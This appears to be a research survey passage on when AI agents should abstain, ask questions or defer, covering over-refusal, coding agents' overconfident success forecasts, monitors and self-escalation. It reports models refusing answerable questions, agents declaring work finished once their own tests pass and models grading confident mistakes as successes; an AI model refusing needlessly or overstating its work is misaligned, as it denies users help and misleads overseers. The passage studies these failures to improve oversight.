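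The risk is *over-refusal*, where the model declines questions it could have answered. Suppose a group of questions look alike to the model and it gets 60% of them wrong. Refusals make up 60% of the training examples for that group, so the model learns to refuse about 60% of the time. If the system always picks the more likely option, it refuses the whole group, including the 40% it would have got right. If the model got only 40% of the group wrong, the system would answer every question in it.

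This amounts to a fixed threshold of 50%, which is right when a mistake is twice as bad as a refusal. The model would act too often in the case of the deleted branches, where a mistake is four times as bad, and refuse too often in a brainstorming session, where a wrong suggestion does little harm. The examples also go out of date, so a model that learns new facts or gains a search tool may keep refusing questions it could now answer.

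Refusals can also spread to unrelated tasks. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes Uncertainty-Sensitive Tuning, which adds a second training stage to address this. The first stage teaches the model to abstain when it is very uncertain, and the second restores its general abilities while keeping some of the caution.

Developers can measure over-refusal by making the model answer the questions it declined. A high refusal rate doesn't by itself show that a model refuses too much, because the model might have got most of those questions wrong. The SimpleQA tests allow a rough check. When told always to give its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right instead of 16.0%, and 76.7% wrong instead of 20.8%. Only about 9% of the additional guesses were right, so most of its abstentions were sensible if answering requires more than a 10% chance of being right.

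### Reinforcement learning with a price on questions

An agent that uses tools can ask the user a question through a tool call. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a test of when to ask during long tasks, gives agents a tool called "ask_user", and a simulated user replies with the details that the researchers removed from the task. A developer could train an agent in the same setting by rewarding it for completing the task. But without a penalty for asking, the agent can raise its expected reward with any question that might help even slightly.

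The simplest correction is a fixed penalty for each question, like the one in LookOut's calculation. This also penalises necessary questions, and if the penalty is too high, the agent goes back to guessing. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises only unnecessary calls, though it covers tools such as web search, not questions to users. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could have solved the problem without the tool. If so, a penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduces the agent's reward. Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the agent to make more calls than it needs. To judge questions in the same way, the second model would need access to whatever the agent could have found out by itself. For a coding agent, that includes everything in the project's files.

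Developers can also limit the number of questions. *IntentRL* (2026) trains assistants that clarify what a user wants before they research a topic and write a report. Its simulated user checks whether each question is repetitive or irrelevant, and the conversation lasts at most nine rounds. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) varies the number of exchanges allowed and the amount of missing detail during training, so the assistant has to learn which questions are most worth asking when it can ask only a few. It then tests the assistants with real users and measures the burden on those users as well as the quality of the result.

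Other work changes the reward for good questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) first measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks and which questions users can answer, then bases the training objective on both. This should discourage technical questions like DeepSeek's. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for the information gained from a question, measured by how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model. Its tests cover question answering, not tool use. In the main setting, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions.

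That reward depends on a simulated user who answers sensibly. In eight ambiguous cases that the researchers checked by hand, a simulator with 7 billion parameters answered consistently with the user's intention every time, but a simulator with 3 billion did so only once. Training with the larger simulator worked about as well as training with GPT-4o. With the smaller simulator, the model asked for clarification on fewer ambiguous questions and gave worse answers after asking, probably because good clarifying questions had often received no reward.

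## Coding agents that forecast their own success

Engineers who give coding agents whole bug reports need a forecast of whether the finished work will be right, so they can decide which tasks to delegate, when to step in and which results to check. A confidence estimate for one short answer is of limited use for these decisions.

### From trivia questions to whole tasks

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed that a language model can learn to predict which factual questions it will answer correctly. They call the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". They asked the model each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict from the question alone what share of its answers were correct. On new trivia questions, the predictions of their largest model were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

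The model's ability to predict its own success carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.69 for predicting which short Python functions it could write and 0.62 for school mathematics problems. Adding Python problems and two other kinds of task to the training raised the Python AUROC to 0.88.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend the idea to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed":

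P(IS) = P(an agent built on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

The information I can be the task description, part of the agent's work or the finished *patch*, the set of changes to the code.

Whether a model can answer a trivia question depends mostly on what it learned in training. A coding agent's success also depends on what it finds in the project's files and on many steps going right, so small errors in judging how reliable each step is can compound. If a task needs 20 independent steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the task succeeds 36% of the time. A forecaster who puts each step at 99% will predict 82%. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation only approximates their success rate. Evidence about past performance also takes longer to collect, because a single attempt at one of the tasks below can take 15 minutes.

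### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding problems from real projects whose solutions change 107 lines on average. A separate agent built on the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success, so the experiment measures how well a model judges the work of a copy of itself. Before the attempt, this agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the patch. A second reviewer was told to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate.

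| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success (%) | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Forecast before the work (%) | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| Forecast after the work (%) | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Forecast after looking for bugs (%) | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

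Every average forecast is far above the true success rate. For all three models, the forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did afterwards, although the forecaster had less information. The differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. With 35 successes or fewer per model, there is too little data to rule out that most of these forecasts are no better than guessing.

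If the pattern is real, one explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The first forecaster gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it would need to know the exact name of an option without being able to look it up. The reviewer who saw the patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

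The models aren't overconfident because they favour their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Doubt during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also asked an agent to forecast success when each attempt was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. From the first forecast to the last, the average fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

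A falling forecast was a poor signal for calling a human, because forecasts fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on the tasks it completed (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so a rule that called a human after a large drop would have been at least as likely to interrupt a successful task as a failing one.

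*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend in several models. Ten models forecast their own success after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified, the easier set of real issue reports. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps, then fell below its starting value because their confidence eventually rose on the failing tasks too. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

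The two experiments may show opposite trends because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues used an observer whose prompt mentioned signs of confusion. If so, a rising or falling forecast may reflect the wording of the request as much as the state of the task.

### Reviewers that look for bugs

Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For example, one patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that a later function would drop the identifier from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

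The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's forecasts by 11 points on successful patches and 12 points on failed ones, so the forecasts were lower but no better at separating the two. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. A developer would want this larger drop on failures, but with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-finding review also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

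The bug-finding review made the three models agree less often. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After the review, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement among three overconfident models is therefore poor evidence that a task is safe to delegate.

### What these forecasts do to a threshold

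If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the agent should submit its patch when its forecast is at least 75% and ask otherwise. The forecasts Gemini made after finishing the work averaged 77% and clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked, so it would submit most of its failures without asking. With a 78% failure rate, submitting every patch would have an expected loss of 0.78 × 4 = 3.12 per task, compared with 1 for asking every time.

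The other models would have the same problem to a lesser degree. Across all three models, the ordinary reviewers forecast a success probability of 0.7 or more for 72% of failed patches. The bug-finding reviewers did so for 45%, still far too many for a team that plans to accept patches with high forecasts unread.

### Recalibration without discrimination

A developer with records of past forecasts and outcomes can correct the overconfidence. A standard method, Platt scaling, replaces each forecast s with

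1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))),

where a and b are the values that best fit the records. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT's ordinary reviews, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the bug-finding prompt achieved.

But, as with temperature scaling, the order of the forecasts stays the same (as long as a is positive), so the AUROC remains 0.58. Suppose that GPT's scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width. With a success rate of 35%, perfectly calibrated forecasts would then lie between about 0.21 and 0.51 for 98% of tasks. The agent would defer practically every time with a threshold of 0.75, and almost never with a threshold below 0.21. The forecast would make a real difference only if a mistake were between about 1.3 and 2 times as bad as asking a question.

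Deferring every time is still much better than submitting every patch, which would have an expected loss of 0.65 × 4 = 2.6 per task, so recalibration is worth doing. But a manager who knew only that GPT succeeds on 35% of such tasks would choose the same policy without a forecast.

As with Agents A and B earlier, an uninformative forecast can have a lower calibration error than an informative one. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, predicted whether a coding agent's next action would run without an error. Always forecasting the average success rate gave a calibration error of 0.008, compared with 0.024 for their trained predictor, but the trained predictor had the better Brier score (0.101 versus 0.129). Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, similarly found that recalibrating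 the probabilities from four small code models made them more accurate but added little predictive skill beyond the overall pass rate.

Correcting the level of confidence helps more when the success rate is close to the threshold. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a short Python task. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could decline. They chose the tasks so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The break-even confidence was also 50%, so a model with even a weak ability to rank tasks could use it to decide which contracts to take.

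Claude Sonnet 3.5 was shown the results of its earlier contracts, and by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers. Its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their stated forecasts, and their losses came from the inflated forecasts.

### Results on newer models

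Some later results are more encouraging than those on SWE-bench Pro. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four models how confident they were in their finished solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The AUROCs ranged from 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.79. But each model wrote its patch in a single call, without the long series of edits and commands that an agent makes. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in many steps using simulated apps, the AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.83.

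Their method, XConf, improves these forecasts using a record of the model's past tasks, including its stated confidence and an independent grade for each. For a new task, XConf finds the 50 past tasks most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It also shows the model its record, asks for a revised forecast, and averages that forecast with the share. On AppWorld, this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. Unlike Platt scaling, XConf can change the order of the forecasts, because two tasks with the same stated confidence may resemble different past tasks.

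The improvement is large enough to matter for deferral. When Gemini 3.5 Flash withheld the 10% of AppWorld tasks with the lowest XConf forecasts, its success rate on the rest rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. Those figures imply that nearly all the withheld tasks were failures, but that about half of all failures were not withheld. The grades on past work have to come from outside the model. When the model graded its own work, the record was worse than one with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes.

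Comparing AUROCs between models can also mislead, because a model that is better at a task has more information with which to judge its answers. Its AUROC can therefore be higher even if it is no better at judging itself. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes this problem and borrows a correction from psychology. The correction compares d′, the model's skill at the task, with meta-d′, the skill an ideal judge would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings use all the available information.

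GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium all had ratios between 0.5 and 1 on three simple tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. All three also became more reluctant to answer when the prompt described answering as risky. These models therefore had some ability to judge their own answers. But the measure works only for choices between two options, so researchers can't use it directly to tell whether one coding agent forecasts better than another or just codes better.

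The strongest models of late 2026 are still overconfident about long tasks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on some cases, but hidden cases determined the final score. The models overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable. They also gave ranges meant to contain the score 80% of the time, but only 55% of the ranges did. Cole and colleagues excluded tasks on which agents already did well, so the overestimate may be smaller on ordinary work.

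The forecasts did help to rank attempts at the same task. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight achieved 41% of the improvement that always choosing the best attempt would have achieved. This helps an agent decide which attempt to submit, but to defer well it must also recognise tasks on which all its attempts are poor.

More checking by the agent didn't solve the problem. Cole and colleagues gave two models an extra hour on finished work, with or without an instruction to validate every change. Agents resubmitted the original unchanged 18% of the time with the instruction and 3% without it, but their scores were no better. Their checks mostly covered kinds of cases they had already tested.

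In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found a similar weakness in agents working through chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the last. The agents tended to declare a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. When models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 reviewed finished code, their verdicts on whether it worked were right only 53% of the time. Outside feedback was more useful. Telling agents that a request had failed hidden tests and allowing one repair raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%, although some repairs broke code that had worked before.

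## How doubt builds up over many steps in research and game-playing agents

A research agent may run dozens of searches before it answers, and an agent playing a text game may make 50 moves before it wins or runs out of time. Designers can have these agents report their confidence at every step, but they also need a forecast of whether the whole task will succeed, early enough for the agent to ask for help.

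### Why step confidence does not add up to task confidence

As with the coding agents, small errors in an agent's confidence about each step compound. If a task needs 20 independent steps that each succeed 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds 54% of the time. An agent that reports 99% confidence in each step will predict 82%.

Multiplying the reported confidence for each step can also give the wrong overall chance of success when every report is accurate. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and are independent, all ten succeed 35% of the time. If they succeed or fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same reading of the instruction, all ten succeed 90% of the time. The step reports are perfectly calibrated in both cases, so a designer can't tell from them which figure applies.

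Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a coin. Their imaginary agent takes two steps, and each succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is calibrated and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never does. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

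p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, from −1 to 1.

A product gives the right answer if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps did*. Let q be that chance for some step, p the step's overall success rate, and R the chance that everything before it went right. Then

q − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R),

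where ρ is now the correlation between success at this step and a clean record up to it. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, a run with a clean record has a 93% chance at the next step if half of all runs are still clean, and a 99% chance if only a tenth are. Even a weak link between steps can therefore matter a great deal in a long task.

When early success makes later success more likely, multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimates the task's success rate. Lin and colleagues found this pattern with both models they tested on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. In chains of linked questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and only barely. A forecast that is far too high, like the 82% above, must therefore have another cause, such as overconfidence at the individual steps.

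These formulas assume that nothing can repair a failed step, but real agents retry searches and correct their own commands. Lin and colleagues therefore also propose comparing an agent's forecasts directly with the outcome of the task. Their metric, the Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error, measures calibration separately at each checkpoint along the trajectory, using only the runs that reach it.

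Checking calibration separately at each step matters because errors at different steps can cancel out. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success. Out of 100 runs, 50 finish before step 40, all successfully, and 20 of the other 50 succeed. If a developer pools the forecasts from steps 5 and 40, 90 of the 150 forecasts belong to successful runs, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated at 60%. In fact, it is underconfident by 10 percentage points at step 5, when 70 of the 100 runs will succeed, and overconfident by 20 at step 40, when only 20 of the remaining 50 will.

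Lin and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in real agents. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and pooling the results hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number.

### Weighting and passing on the doubt of each step

Some methods combine the uncertainty of the steps in more elaborate ways. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) weights each step according to the agent's situation, so doubt at a critical step can count for more than doubt at a routine one. UProp splits a decision's uncertainty into a part that comes from the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions. For example, an agent booking a flight may be sure which flight on 3 May is cheapest, but it inherits any doubt about whether the customer meant 3 May.

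*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested controls inspired by SAUP on five models, with agents serving customers of a shop, an airline or a phone company. Across 15 combinations of model and task type, the best of these controls had an average AUROC of 0.434 at predicting which runs would succeed, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Using only the probability of the agent's last action gave an average AUROC of 0.53. SAUP was designed for agents that write out a thought before each action, and one version needs training labels that these tasks lack, so the result doesn't show that SAUP fails in its original setting. The paper did not test UProp.

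Simpler ways of combining steps were also unreliable. For one Qwen model on the phone company's tasks, averaging the probabilities of its actions gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the probability of its first action gave 0.228. The best method differed between models and tasks, so a developer would have to test the options on each new agent.

Other signals did better on average. Bouchard and Chauhan asked each model to judge the transcript of its own run. In another test, they ran the task three more times and compared the actions taken. With the best variant picked for each combination, the average AUROC was 0.691 for self-judgement and 0.705 for comparing actions, though picking the variants afterwards inflates both figures. Runs can also agree because they all failed in the same way. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the phone company's tasks, where a judge's verdict on whether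 its runs reached the same outcome had an AUROC of 0.342.

### Confidence halfway through a search

Those scores all describe finished runs. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open models through long research tasks to find out when confidence becomes informative. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find on the web, and from the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search the web and read pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run, and reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

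At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities each averaged 0.60 or less. All five were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Training classifiers on all the signals together didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to *path switching*, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. They detected it by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. In one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over its first four searches, as it tried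 the clues separately and then together. The fourth search led to the right man. If the agent had been set to call a human whenever its confidence fell below 60, it would have been interrupted at the search that solved the problem.

Confidence became more informative after the last switch. Harder questions cause more switching and might also make confidence less reliable, so Li and colleagues checked easy, medium and hard questions separately for one model. On medium questions, AUROC rose from 0.539 just before the last switch to 0.821 five steps after it, and easy and hard questions showed the same pattern. An agent can't use this directly because a switch can be identified as the last only after the run ends.

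The wording of the request may partly explain the weak early results. In the main experiments, the agents rated how likely the current step was to produce useful information. Li and colleagues also tried two wordings about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks, and saw the same late rise. But with both wordings, they asked for the chance of success if the agent continued on its current path, not the chance allowing for later changes of direction, which is what a supervisor would want to know.

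For deferral, it matters a lot whether confidence is measured halfway through a run or at the end. Halfway through, a rule that flags every run with confidence below 90 would have flagged nearly all of them. It would have caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs were failures, barely more than the 62% of all runs that failed on average. At the end, the same rule would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs were failures.

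Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. In the first, whenever the agent's confidence dropped below 80, it paused to reflect and make a new plan. In the second, the agent finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90, started again with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models tested, on all three benchmarks. The same model continued the work in both methods, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person or a stronger model could have helped midway.

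A separate monitor may give an earlier warning than the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues used a second model, GLM-5.1, to monitor another agent's BrowseComp runs for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, the second model's AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the second model.

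### When a restart comes too late

Restarting works for research because searching and reading change nothing outside the agent. But if an agent emails the wrong person at its third step and its confidence is low at its thirtieth, restarting won't undo the email. It can also add to the damage. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of sending a stray email, three attempts have about a 27% chance of sending at least one.

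Deciding when to step in depends on whether a mistake can be undone, as well as how likely it is. Lin and colleagues define the *intervention advantage* as the expected utility of intervening now minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue. For a single step with a perfect helper, this amounts to Chow's rule. If the risk of a mistake is 30%, an agent should ask before sending an email when misdirecting it would be 40 times as bad as asking a question, but not before opening a file when opening the wrong one would be no worse than asking.

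An agent's confidence midway through a task may be more useful when its actions have lasting effects. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.655 and 0.781 at the halfway point for three models, which is better than in web research. Agents also changed direction less often, an average of 2.1 times per run, perhaps because their earlier commands had already altered their working files. But an agent has to decide whether to ask about an irreversible command before running it, so a halfway check comes too late for one near the start.

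### ReDAct hands over single steps

In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small, cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes each action. The system then calculates u = −log g, where g is the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities, the score that Kim and Kang used for answers. For example, u is about 0.11 when g is 0.9 and about 0.69 when g is 0.5. When u is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model takes over again at the next step.

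The score covers only the action, because the reasoning before it was less informative. To compare the two, Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as helpful or unhelpful. The score's AUROC was 0.684 when computed on the action and 0.616 when computed on the reasoning.

Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold to limit how often the small model calls the larger one. In 100 practice games that the small model played alone, the chosen value would have triggered about five calls per game. The choice doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so the same threshold applies to harmless and ruinous moves.

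The table shows results for 400 ALFWorld games of at most 50 steps, with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| | Games won (%) | Calls to GPT-5.2 | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3 | 0 | 9.22 |
| Handover at random steps | 77.0 | 1,487 | 14.15 |
| Handover at uncertain steps | 80.8 | 1,447 | 16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3 | 9,898 | about 45 |

The pair did at least as well as GPT-5.2 alone, with about 15% as many calls and a little over a third of the cost. Random handovers added 8.7 of the 12.5 points, so most of the gain came from having a stronger model take some of the steps. Handing over uncertain steps beat random handover by a margin small enough to be chance in this comparison, but it also came out ahead with the other pairs of models. In MiniGrid, where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, the same pair won 95.0%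 of games, compared with 93.0% for random handover and 99.0% for GPT-5.2 alone.

In ALFWorld, most of the handovers came late in a game. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model grows less certain as a failing run goes on, so the signal partly detects failures that have already begun. Many of the unhelpful steps were repeated visits to the same place, and a stronger model can still win the game after those, whereas it couldn't undo an action like sending an email.

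### Self-escalation as a stopping problem

ReDAct judges each step separately. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes *Bayesian self-escalation*, in which a small model gathers evidence about its chances of success as it writes an answer, and can hand the whole task to a larger model once, permanently.

The estimate starts at the small model's usual success rate, say 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. After each token, the system measures a signal, such as how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were. It then multiplies the odds by the signal's frequency in successful answers divided by its frequency in failed ones. If a signal is three times as common in failures, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the estimated chance of success falls from 60% to 33%. The system learns these ratios from past answers with known outcomes, so the raw signal needn't be calibrated.

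At each token the system compares two costs:

- handing over costs c_l + (1 − q)c_w, the earlier formula for a fallible helper, with q now the larger model's accuracy
- continuing costs one more token plus the expected cost of deciding again with the new evidence

The system works these out backwards from the last token, where no more evidence can arrive. The paper's simpler rule, described earlier in the discussion of delay, compares handing over now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of waiting for one more token before deciding.

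In a simulation, the penalty is 1 for a mistake, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens, and the larger model is right 90% of the time. The small model hands over when its estimated chance of being right is below a threshold. That chance starts at 0.60. Under the simple rule, the threshold after the first token is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828, so the small model hands over 62% of questions after a single token. The optimal threshold starts near 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08 and jumps to 0.75 at the last token. Waiting for another token adds only 0.002 to the penalty, so the small model should hand over early only when it has almost certainly failed.

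| | Right answers (%) | Cost of computing | Total cost with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1 | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Large model alone | 90.1 | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple rule | 93.4 | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8 | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0 | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The pair beats the large model only because the simulation makes the large model equally accurate on easy and hard questions. A single well-chosen threshold does almost as well as the full calculation, but the full calculation lets a developer compute new thresholds when prices change, without collecting new data.

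The paper also reports a test on 257 short Python tasks, in which a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. The test used a constant threshold of 0.5, so it did not test optimal stopping. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks, the large one alone 80.9%, and the two together 74.7%. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned many answers early. A system that always finished the small model's answer before deciding whether to hand over reached about the same accuracy as the pair, but needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone. These figures count all tokens equally, although a token from the larger model costs more, so they don't show how much money either system would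 save.

Even perfect routing could have solved only 83.3% of the tasks, because both models failed on the rest. The estimate of success improved as the answer grew, from an AUROC of 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end. Early handovers therefore save the most computing but rely on the least reliable estimates. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in web research.

Wrong answers that look like right ones do the most harm. When the simulation gave 30% of failing answers the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over only 37% of questions, down from 47%, even though it needed more help.

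### Doubt that one agent does not pass on

In self-escalation, one model passes text to another, such as its unfinished answer and the results of any tool calls, because the two models may have incompatible internals. This text often leaves out how unsure the first model was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of systems in which agents pass work to one another. A search query, a filled-in form or a short answer looks equally sound whether the agent that produced it was nearly certain or almost guessing.

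In one example, an agent chooses among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the same top query both times, so the receiver can't tell the cases apart.

This can lead a later agent to act when it should ask, even if it uses a confidence threshold. Suppose these probabilities are accurate and a second agent answers correctly 90% of the time when it gets the right query, and never otherwise. The true chance of a right answer is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, in the first case and 0.36 × 0.9, or about 32%, in the second. If the second agent assumes the query is right, it reports 90% both times. With a threshold of 75%, it acts in both cases, although it should ask in the second, where the query was nearly a guess.

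The second agent can examine the query and form its own doubts, but it can't recover the alternatives the first agent rejected. Attaching a confidence score to the query would help, and Shi and colleagues found that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tested. But as with the cluster agent, the second agent can't tell from one number whether to search again, check a source or ask the user.

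Shi and colleagues propose passing along part of the first model's internal activations. In a small experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters used web search to answer each question 20 times. The researchers marked a question as uncertain if its answers varied widely in meaning, then trained predictors to recognise uncertain questions from what the model passed along. Predictors given the activations did better than those given only the answer, or the answer with a score or a written description of the doubt.

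The experiment tested whether the predictor could detect disagreement among answers, not whether the answers were wrong or whether a second agent would make better decisions. Passing activations also requires access to the first model's internals and a receiver that can use them, and people can't read activations. In the search example, a plain list of the three queries with their probabilities would be enough for the second agent to try all three.

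## What happens to deferral when the data change

A threshold for asking works only if confidence means the same thing on new cases as it did on the cases used to choose the threshold. *Distribution shift* is a difference between these two sets of cases. A coding agent may encounter it when another team starts using the agent, when a supplier changes one of its tools, or when people give it longer jobs than before.

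### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections, some based on news articles or web pages. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly but only 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

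On unfamiliar questions, the system's confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer, did not fall as far as its accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right on about 80% of SQuAD questions and about 45% of unfamiliar ones. When it answered as many questions as it could while staying 80% accurate overall, it was right on 92% of the SQuAD questions it answered but only 58% of the unfamiliar ones.

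Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. It uses passage length, answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. The table shows the share of questions each system could answer at a given accuracy.

| | Answered at 80% accuracy (%) | Answered at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
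| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The calibrator needed 2,000 labelled questions from outside SQuAD to perform best, but they did not have to come from the collection used in the test. It gained most when the collection that supplied those questions was similar to the test collection. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, where the questions require several facts. Developers therefore benefit from guessing roughly what kind of unfamiliar cases will arise. Some of the measured overconfidence came from faulty grading. For one pairing of collections, the researchers sampled confident answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were acceptable.

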